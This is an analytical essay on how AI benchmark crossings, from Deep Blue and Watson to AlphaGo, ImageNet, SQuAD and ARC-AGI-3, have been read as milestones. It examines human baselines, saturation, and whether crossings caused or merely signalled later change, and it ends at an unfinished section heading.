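# Benchmark results as milestones in AI: what they were taken to mean and what followed

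## What a benchmark crossing is and what it can be a sign of

In January 2018 a program from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, and a Microsoft program scored 82.65. Both exceeded the human score of 82.304. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported the results and quoted Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, as saying that the technology would decrease "the need for human input in an unprecedented way".

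Researchers, companies and journalists have long treated results like this one as markers of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Chess was the best-known target for decades. The quiz show Jeopardy!, the board game Go, image labelling, protein structures and mathematics came later. How impressive such a result is doesn't determine how much it indicates about coming economic or social change, and we need a few definitions to keep the two questions separate.

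### Benchmarks, baselines and crossings

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. Contests such as chess matches also count. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of the benchmarks common in machine learning: a problem (such as identifying a handwritten digit in a small image), a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a measure of error, and a public leaderboard.

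A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark, used as the line to beat. A *crossing* occurs when an AI system first reaches a stated line, usually a human baseline or a champion's level. It becomes a *milestone* when some community treats it as marking a stage of technological progress, which depends on more than the margin of victory. In 1997 the program Logistello won all six games against the world Othello champion, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of a yearly survey of the field. Deep Blue's chess victory that year is better remembered, though.

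Human baselines are often unreliable. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. They then tested 153 people, who got 66.9% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the lower score and 6 beat the higher one. For the seven models in between, whether a crossing had happened depended on viewing conditions that benchmark papers almost never report.

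The human score on SQuAD was a soft line of this kind. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) reports that the people whose answers set it had about 24 seconds a question and earned six cents an answer. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg told Full Fact that SQuAD's makers had collected these answers to check the quality of the questions, not to measure how well people read. On one question, two people answered "Scottish Parliament building" and a third answered "Edinburgh", and the disagreement lowered the human score.

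The *test set-up*, meaning the tools, instructions and software around a model during the test, can matter as much as the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes the difference. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the other, OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse earlier work.

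OpenAI had disputed the same point over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official set-up, where the software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder reported the company's view that no benchmark measures a model apart from the technology around it. That seems right, and it makes crossings harder to date, because a system can cross a line after someone rewrites the surrounding software, without a new model. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result and reports them separately.

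A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Models can pass the human line without saturating a benchmark, because they may still differ clearly from one another, as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, then computes $S = e^{-R^2}$. $S$ approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an $S$ of 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

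The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a test of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, $S$ is about 0.8 with the square root but practically zero with the full number. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same saturation category, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed.

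Within eleven weeks of Astra's crossing on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 100%, 99.09% and 97.72%.

### Three claims people make from a crossing

A *capability claim* is that a crossing shows the system can do the kind of task tested. An *intelligence claim* is that the crossing shows general or human-like intelligence, and an *impact claim* is that it shows economic or social change is near. On SQuAD, only the capability claim was true.

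Every SQuAD question came with a short paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer was always a phrase in that paragraph. The capability claim holds in the narrow sense that the programs could pick out the phrase about as reliably as hurried, badly paid people could.

Fortune's headline made a much broader claim, about reading in general. Jia and Liang (2017) had published evidence against that claim six months before the crossing. They tested sixteen published models on SQuAD paragraphs with an added sentence that neither changed the correct answer nor misled people. The models' average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75% to 36%. The two record-breaking models of January 2018 were not tested, so the size of the drop for those two is an open question. Still, someone who had understood the paragraph would not lose half the marks because of one irrelevant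 sentence, and a higher score on the unaltered test is no reason to think the weakness had gone.

WRAL TechWire reported that Luo acknowledged a significant number of workers would probably lose their jobs. He named customer service, museum tutorials and answers to patients' medical questions as uses. But nobody in customer service gives the program the right paragraph and guarantees that it contains the answer. Alibaba had also used the technology to answer customers' questions during Singles Day, its big shopping festival, before the crossing, so an employer could learn very little more from the program passing the human score by 0.136 of a point. Full Fact called the result "an academic milestone not a practical one". The impact claim is that the crossing *shows* the change to be near, so it would be false even if chatbots took over such work years later.

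Freiesleben and Zezulka give a general account of why the claims come apart. A score supports a wider conclusion only together with extra assumptions, and each widening needs more of them:

- To expect the same error on new data of the same kind, one must assume that the test questions stayed independent of the model, that they are a fair sample, and that there are enough of them.
- To expect it on other benchmarks, one must also assume that performance survives a change of data, problem and scoring rule.
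- To speak of the task in general ("reading", "recognising images"), one must assume that the benchmark captures what matters about the task.
- To act on the score, one must assume that it reflects usefulness for the purpose, treats subgroups fairly and has no bad effects on the wider system.

A claim about impact also needs assumptions about costs, the law and the rest of a worker's job. Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed ImageNet, the image-labelling test, and found that the ranking of models carries over to other image tests much better than their absolute scores do. A crossing depends on an absolute score, so it is a poor guide to whether a model would reach the same score on another test.

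Games are an older source of claims about machine intelligence. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, explains that people often take skill at an intellectual game as a sign of intelligence, and that games do require planning and reasoning under uncertainty. But games are also closed worlds, in which a short tutorial can list every object and every legal move. AI models can also succeed at a hard test while failing at something most people find easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test read 50.1% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people.

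The argument over Astra was similar. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) found the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but no proof of AGI, and suspected that the model would struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 score could not settle whether Astra was AGI. OpenAI also did not report a result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

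### Sign and cause

When a large change follows a crossing, the crossing may have been a *sign* that the change was already coming, a *cause* that helped bring it about by drawing attention, or both. To tell these apart, one has to ask whether the change would have arrived on the same timetable if nobody had staged the contest or published the score. If so, the crossing was only a sign.

There are good reasons to expect benchmarks to cause some of what follows them. DARPA, the American military research agency, adopted shared tests in the late 1980s because it needed to know whether the projects it funded were making progress, so benchmarks were tied to funding from the start. Cohn notes that just announcing a competition draws researchers to a problem, partly for prestige and careers. Akhtar and colleagues state that scores increasingly influence investment, marketing and policy, though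 they do not measure this influence.

Forecasts based on milestones are harder to assess because a forecast can help cause the outcome it describes. Investors who believe a claim about a milestone's impact may fund the companies that then make the claim come true. A boom after a milestone is therefore weak evidence that the milestone had any predictive value.

### Questions for each case

Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular crossing.

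1. What did people claim beforehand, and what did they claim at the time?
2. What followed, and after what *lag* (the time between the crossing and the change it was said to announce)?
3. Would it have followed anyway?
4. Which similar crossings had no sequel?

Claims made before a benchmark crossing carry more weight than those made afterwards, since nobody could have fitted them to the outcome. AI Index reports that some computer scientists in the 1950s expected a machine to beat the world chess champion by 1967, thirty years before one did. The time between a crossing and a later change also matters, because some change will follow any event if one waits enough decades. Judging whether the change would have happened anyway requires a comparison, such as a trend that began before the crossing or a similar field without one.

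Crossings that nothing followed are the easiest to forget, and leaving them out overstates how often change follows a crossing. A crossing often becomes famous because something followed it, so a study of famous crossings has partly selected its cases by their outcome. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that systems crossed a human line on 100 of these benchmarks and that visible economic change followed 10 of those crossings. Suppose also that writers remember only 12 of the crossings, including 9 that were followed by change. A study of those 12 would find that change followed 75% of crossings, when the true rate was 10%.

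Nobody has the full list that would correct for this. Many benchmarks have no human baseline to cross, as Kang and colleagues found for image questions. The bias could also run the other way in some cases, if an obscure crossing changed a specialised trade and no one connected the two. But AI Index's 2019 list of 18 human-level milestones gives some idea of what gets forgotten. It includes a Microsoft-owned team's maximum score at Ms. Pac-Man and comes with a warning that such results "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks".

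### Main crossings, 1997–2026

| Date | Test | Line crossed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess match (Deep Blue) | Reigning world champion | AI Index |
| 2011 | Jeopardy! (Watson) | Two former winners | AI Index |
| 2015 | ImageNet image labelling | Human error rate of about 5% | Freiesleben and Zezulka; AI Index |
| March 2016 | Go match (AlphaGo) | Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players | AI Index |
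| January 2017 | Two-player no-limit poker (Libratus) | Four top players | AI Index |
| 2017 | Skin cancer classification | 21 dermatologists | AI Index |
| January 2018 | SQuAD reading test | Human score of 82.304 | Fortune |
| 2019 | StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | A top professional player | AI Index |
| 2020 | CASP protein structure prediction (AlphaFold) | All earlier methods, by a wide margin | Freiesleben and Zezulka |
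| 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad (Gemini Deep Think) | Gold-medal standard | Stanford HAI |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6 Astra) | Median human's number of actions, on 96% of levels | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6.2), in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models | Maximum score | ARC Prize |

### Kinds of evidence

Case histories can establish the order of events, the lag and sometimes the mechanism, but a handful of them is too few to establish a rate. Studies of AI researchers can show how a score came to stand for progress, and who had reason to want that. A declaration, contract or law that depends on a score can show causation fairly directly, because people have tied money or duties to the score. Forecasts made before the event can show whether people who followed benchmarks anticipated more of what happened than people who did not. Tests on real work can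 measure how close a high-scoring system comes to finishing a job. Data on jobs, productivity and investment can show whether a change occurred and how large it was, but seldom which crossing, if any, it was related to.

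## Case histories: chess, Jeopardy! and Go

Computer chess has an unusually good record of what people expected a milestone to bring, because they began writing down their expectations nearly fifty years before computers reached it. In the first article on programming a computer to play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the American mathematician Claude Shannon admitted that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance". But he hoped that solving it would help in developing machines that could route telephone calls, translate languages and make decisions in simplified military operations, all of which he thought possible "in the immediate future".

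### Why chess became the test

Shannon started with chess partly for technical reasons. Its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor too hard, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. He also pointed out that most people believed skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

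Checkers and Go would also have met the technical requirements. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger looks to the game's culture and history to explain what set chess apart. Chess had been a byword for intellect in Europe for centuries, he writes, and since the 1770s audiences had paid to see the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess machine with a man hidden inside. Many early programmers played chess. Players had a standard notation, so decades of master games were ready to feed into a computer, and they had numerical ratings. On the Elo scale, which most players now use, someone rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

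A chess program could enter tournaments and earn a rating on the same scale as people, while researchers working on language had no comparable measure. Having such a measure mattered in the 1970s, when the critical Lighthill Report led to cuts in AI funding and the field badly needed to show progress. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered a further incentive of $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

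The best-known forecast about chess dates from November 1957, when the economist Herbert Simon read out an address at a banquet in Pittsburgh that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it, but this took forty. They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics would take seriously within the same ten years. The surrounding passages, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), were bolder still. Simon and Newell thought that computers would soon take on the loosely defined decisions that executives make by judgement, and would in time handle as wide a range of problems as people do.

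Others tied chess directly to general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone, and that a program that could would be generally intelligent and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). Garry Kasparov, the world champion, made a similar argument in 1989. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), he said that a computer able to beat the champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible. Both men made their claims before a computer had beaten the champion, so that result could test them.

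### How a program searches for a move

In 1950 Shannon described minimax, the method that eventually won. The program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth. It gives each final position a number, for instance by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracting Black's total from White's. Then it works backwards, assuming that Black always picks the lowest number and White the highest. In Shannon's small example White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, which makes roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and about $10^{120}$ for a whole game, so no computer can search to the end. But the same program plays better on a faster computer because it can look further ahead.

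In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points. By the standard Elo formula, a player with that advantage should score about 80% against the weaker one. Ensmenger describes the gain from hardware as linear, which overstates it, since each further 242 points takes another tenfold increase in computing power.

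Thompson and colleagues also estimate that computing power explains 88% of the variation in the programs' strength. That figure doesn't reliably show how much hardware contributed, because computing power and software both improved steadily over those sixty years and a regression can't easily separate their effects. According to a study they mention, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have reached Kasparov's level years before IBM did with a supercomputer.

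### The 1997 match

IBM's Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The company organised a rematch in Manhattan in May 1997 and put up $1.1 million in prize money. Deep Blue ran on 30 processors with 480 custom-made chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It also used chess knowledge, including about 8,000 features for judging a position, most of which the team had set by hand with advice from grandmasters.

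Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth, he made a mistake on his seventh move in a well-known opening and resigned after nineteen moves. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5. But people following the match on the internet soon discovered that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

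In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) called the result a milestone but thought that Kasparov had played the better chess. They also thought Deep Blue had yet to show that it could beat the other top grandmasters. It never got the chance, because IBM dismantled it. This hardly matters to the longer history. Exactly when computers overtook the best human players was partly luck, but the trend of improving chess programs was not, and Kasparov later wrote that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue.

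Experts disagreed about what had made the difference since 1996. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) presented two views of the match. In one, Simon, forty years after his forecast, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. They pointed out that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled, which let it look ahead a fraction of a move further. This fits the figures from Thompson and colleagues, which show that doubling a program's speed adds about 73 rating points, enough to score 60% against the older version. The Computer History Museum holds that Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs of twenty years earlier and won mainly by being faster. Both accounts can be right, since Simon and Munakata were explaining fifteen months of progress and the museum two decades.

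Newsweek had put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Afterwards, in an article titled "Be Afraid", the columnist Charles Krauthammer compared Deep Blue to an ape straightening its back. Simon and Munakata noticed that IBM avoided the term AI and talked about its parallel computers instead. The company could profit from the press's larger claims without making them itself. Publicity is the best-documented economic effect of the match. IBM estimated that the match brought it $500 million of free publicity, twice as much as the one in 1996. Its share price also rose by more than $10 to a record. Neither figure is a reliable measure of the match's effect, since IBM had an incentive to estimate high and share prices move for many reasons.

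Deep Blue could not read a book or hold a conversation about poetry, so the intelligence claims of 1979 and 1989 were wrong. Hofstadter had reached that conclusion by 1996, before Deep Blue won a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said, and added that one can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping wings. Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to the 1997 defeat, but the article he cites for it dates from 1996.

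The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison for the opposite purpose. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. He argued that any explanation of intelligence will have to break it down into steps that are not intelligent themselves, so the fact that Deep Blue's search is "blind" doesn't rule out intelligence. He called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent and extremely narrow. Shannon had foreseen that people would have to either accept that machines can think or define thinking more narrowly, and after the match they could still choose either.

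### Whether chess led AI astray

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a different complaint, about how computer chess had developed. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds fast. A month after the match, McCarthy wrote in a book review, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy 1997), that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing. That would have produced a little science, he added, but mostly "very fast fruit flies".

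McCarthy described techniques that chess programmers had neglected in their pursuit of wins. Early programs discarded unpromising moves without examining them, as people do, and one Soviet program could recognise that a move was bad because a similar move had failed in a parallel position. Programmers dropped both techniques once computing power won more games. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, which chess programs never learned to do. McCarthy argued that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as before, but programs could no longer search deeply. He had already complained in a 1989 draft, before Deep Blue's victory, that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science.

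Ensmenger develops the complaint into a historical argument about how a benchmark can shape a field. Ratings and tournaments rewarded wins, and minimax produced more of them with every new generation of computers. It was also easy to program and hard to break, so it spread quickly. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the more selective, human-like approach that Shannon had preferred. But minimax requires very little understanding of chess, let alone of thought, so researchers learned little from its success that they could use elsewhere. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess drew attention away from more productive work and "ultimately produced little in terms of fundamental theoretical insights".

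Ensmenger's argument is convincing about computer chess but less so about AI as a whole. In the 1980s much of the field had moved to expert systems, programs built from specialists' if-then rules, and the Computer History Museum judges that chess programs had become largely irrelevant to the rest of AI by the time Kasparov lost. Most researchers were ignoring chess, so it can't have been guiding their work. Ensmenger also wrote that computer chess had no second act. Six years later DeepMind produced AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, and Kasparov has cited it as proof that chess is still a laboratory for studying thought. But AlphaZero was developed from a Go program, so in this case the idea came to chess from another game.

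IBM's *Deep Blue*, the natural place to look for evidence against Ensmenger, credits the machine with a wide influence on financial modelling, data mining and drug development, but names no drug, bank or product. IBM did found a Deep Computing Institute in 1999 and later built other highly parallel machines. These share with Deep Blue the practice of splitting a calculation among many processors, but IBM was already selling the parallel computer on which Deep Blue ran, the RS/6000 SP, and the new parts of Deep Blue were chips that could only play chess.

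Ten years later, David Stork, a pattern recognition specialist who had written about the match for IBM's website, gave Hoekenga a more careful account. He said parallel processing suits problems that break into nearly independent parts, such as different lines of play or the air flowing over different parts of a plane. It helps much less with tasks like vision, which he considered more central to intelligence. The applications that Simon and Munakata hoped for in 1997 included medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and earthquake prediction, and most of them are closer to the tasks that Stork said parallel processing helps less.

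Deep Blue was a sign of how much computing power a large company could now bring to a problem. Thompson and colleagues found that more computing power also improved results in fields with economic value, such as weather forecasting. A tenfold increase made three-day temperature forecasts more accurate by about a third of a degree. Weather services would have bought faster computers even if Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov.

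### Watson and the promise in medicine

In February 2011 IBM's program Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci and colleagues, 2010) describes how the program analysed each clue, searched a large store of text for possible answers, and scored each candidate with many separate algorithms. It then combined these scores into a level of confidence and pressed the buzzer only if the confidence was high enough.

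The day after the last episode, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced that they would bring the technology to medicine and expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. In 2013 IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas presented a joint project as part of a mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. IBM set up a Watson Health division in 2015 and spent roughly $4 billion on companies that held medical data.

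MD Anderson's project ended without a product in regular use. University of Texas auditors reported that the centre had spent $62 million on the project. In 2018 the medical news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from Watson's cancer adviser. According to the documents, IBM had trained the adviser on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. IBM sold most of Watson Health's assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

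Some of the evidence was favourable. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that Watson's advice agreed with the decisions of specialists at a hospital in Bangalore in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. This doesn't show that patients did any better, however, and a hospital that already has such specialists gains little from a program that gives the same advice.

Success at *Jeopardy!* had been a poor guide to performance in medicine. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short correct answer, and IBM's researchers had found that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. A patient's record is incomplete and full of abbreviations, good doctors disagree about treatment, and it may take years to learn who was right. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) adds that doctors sometimes change their practice because of one important trial with very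 few patients, while a system that weighs evidence statistically will give that trial almost no weight.

Watson did not have the promised impact on medicine within the timetable IBM had set. Its *Jeopardy!* win gave IBM a famous name under which to market a medical business and gave hospitals a reason to pay for trials, but that spending did not produce the promised result. Language models built on quite different technology have since found uses in medicine, but they draw little on Watson.

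### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

The methods that worked for chess failed at Go, where a position can offer up to 361 moves. In 1997 a scientist told the New York Times that a computer might need a century to win. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

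AlphaGo also used that power differently. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of neural network, which are programs that learn from examples. One learned to pick out moves worth considering from the games of strong players, and the other learned to estimate who was winning from games the program played against itself. AlphaGo used both to search ahead. McCarthy had written in 1997 that Go would force programs to discard most moves unexamined, and the first network does much the same by steering the search towards a few of them. He had also called it "absolutely necessary" to divide the board into parts, but AlphaGo has no separate step for that.

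The largest claim about the match is that Lee Sedol's defeat led China to put billions of dollars into AI. The Computer History Museum attributes this argument to Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher who became a venture capitalist in China. He has called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending far more on science. If he is right, AlphaGo's win was itself a very powerful cause of later AI investment. The dates allow a partial test of his claim.

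| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | China's State Council names AI as one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 17 March 2016 | South Korea announces 1 trillion won for AI over five years |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year plan for AI |
| March 2017 | China's science minister says that a national AI plan is in preparation |
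| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan |

China made AI a national priority in 2015, eight months before the match in Seoul. The three-year plan came only two months after that match, but its title includes the words "Internet Plus", which shows that it carried out the 2015 policy. Ke Jie's defeat, which opens Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, cannot have prompted the plan of July 2017 either, because officials were already drafting it when he lost.

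The 2017 plan was much more ambitious than the earlier ones and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In it, the State Council attributed the recent progress of AI to the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science, and did not mention AlphaGo. The omission is only weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because a government has little reason to credit an American company's product in an official plan. The New York Times, however, reported in 2017 that professors who had advised the Chinese government described Lee Sedol's defeat as a kind of Sputnik moment. They were closer to the decision than most people, though anyone who wants money for a field benefits from the story that a rival has just pulled ahead.

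Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, and France, Britain and Germany made large commitments in 2018, although few people in these countries follow Go. Governments were responding to the general progress of machine learning, and China, with its big internet companies, would very probably have done so too without AlphaGo. AlphaGo may have made China's 2017 plan more ambitious or brought it forward by some months, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it started China's investment.

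The case for a causal effect is stronger in South Korea. The government announced its fund, worth about $860 million, two days after the final game, and President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. Some of the preparation must have come earlier, because two days is too short to draft a five-year programme. But the timing and the president's explanation both point to the match, while neither the timing nor the official explanation does in China's case.

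### What professional Go players learned

The best-measured consequence of these milestones is the change in how professionals play Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a Go program stronger than any person to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance that the program's own choice would have given. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and the quality of these new moves improved.

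The match itself may not have caused this. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues studied 749,190 moves from the years around the public release of a strong Go program that players could consult at home. Players' moves improved most early in the game, where they can prepare with the program beforehand, and younger players gained more than older ones. This suggests that professionals learned mainly by working with the software. They would presumably have learned as much from it without the match, although the match's fame surely made them quicker to try it.

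The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had expected something similar for chess. Writing alongside Simon and Munakata in 1997, he predicted that computers would become patient tutors and that players would improve faster, and he saw no reason why people should stop playing. Lee Sedol, by contrast, retired in November 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was now an opponent that nobody could defeat.

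## Case history: image recognition and the radiologists

AlphaGo's neural networks belonged to a family of methods that already dominated image recognition. Their rise in that field began in 2012 at a yearly contest that used ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Programs passed the contest's human score in 2015. The next year Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won in 2012, advised people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Radiology has since become the best-known test of whether success on a benchmark predicts what will happen to a profession.

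### The ImageNet contest

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, including abacuses, container ships and more than 120 breeds of dog. The organisers then scored the programs on 100,000 other photographs whose labels they kept secret.

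Each photograph had only one label, because labelling everything in it would have cost too much. If a photograph showed a strawberry next to an apple, a program had no way to know which of them the label named. The organisers therefore let programs give five answers and counted a photograph as correct if any of the five matched its label. The *top-five error* is the share of photographs on which all five answers miss:

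$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if answer $j$ matches the label of photograph $i$ and 1 if it doesn't.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, later known as AlexNet. Its error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2% using an older method in which people design the features that a program looks for. The previous year's winner had about the same error as the runner-up, so the older methods seemed to have stalled.

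*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, February 2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first below the human figure of 5.1%. The same Microsoft group won that year's contest with another network, ResNet. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the task in 2017, when the winning error was less than half the human figure.

| Year | System | Top-five error |
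|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Contest winner | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | He and colleagues, outside the contest | 4.94% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

### A human baseline of one person

The 5.1% error rate that became "human-level performance" is one person's score, the better of two. Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who often missed the right answer because they didn't know it was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly a minute each and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

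With 1,500 images, the 95% margin of error on that score is about 1.1 points. The program of February 2015 beat the annotator's score by only 0.16 of a point, which is too little to show whether it was better than the annotator. ResNet's 3.57% is low enough to show that it was better than at least this annotator. *Introduction to Computer Vision* wrongly calls ResNet the first system below the human figure, but ResNet's result is the safer one to treat as the point when programs passed the annotator.

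The annotator and the programs also made different kinds of mistake. Russakovsky and colleagues traced 37% of the annotator's errors to confusing similar breeds or species and another 24% to overlooking a category. GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, made 21% of its errors on small or thin objects and 13% on photographs altered with a colour filter. The annotator never missed an object because it was small or thin. A program could therefore improve its score relative to people's considerably by learning to distinguish dog breeds. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machines see better than people in general.

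The labels are also a problem. Russakovsky and colleagues judged that about 0.3% of them were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images, a separate set that researchers use to check their programs, and put the figure at about 12%. If the test images are similarly mislabelled, both the annotator and ResNet must often have included a wrong label among their five answers, since both had errors well below 12%. A network trained on over a million labels has a much better chance than a person of learning which mistakes the labellers tend to make.

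*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by AI Impacts, estimates how long programs took to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. AI Impacts, which studies the history of AI progress, asked five people to classify ImageNet images without practice. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed the median in 2012 and programs passed the trained annotator in 2015, so the crossing took three years, compared with more than 14 years to reach the untrained level.

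Three years is a rough figure, as AI Impacts makes clear, because the five people were staff and friends, and nobody knows how well a talented person could do with long practice. If the weaker annotator's 12% error is used as the trained level, the gap shrinks to one year, because the 2013 winner had an error of 11.7%. Whichever level is used, programs moved through the human range much faster than they had approached it.

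### The turn to neural networks

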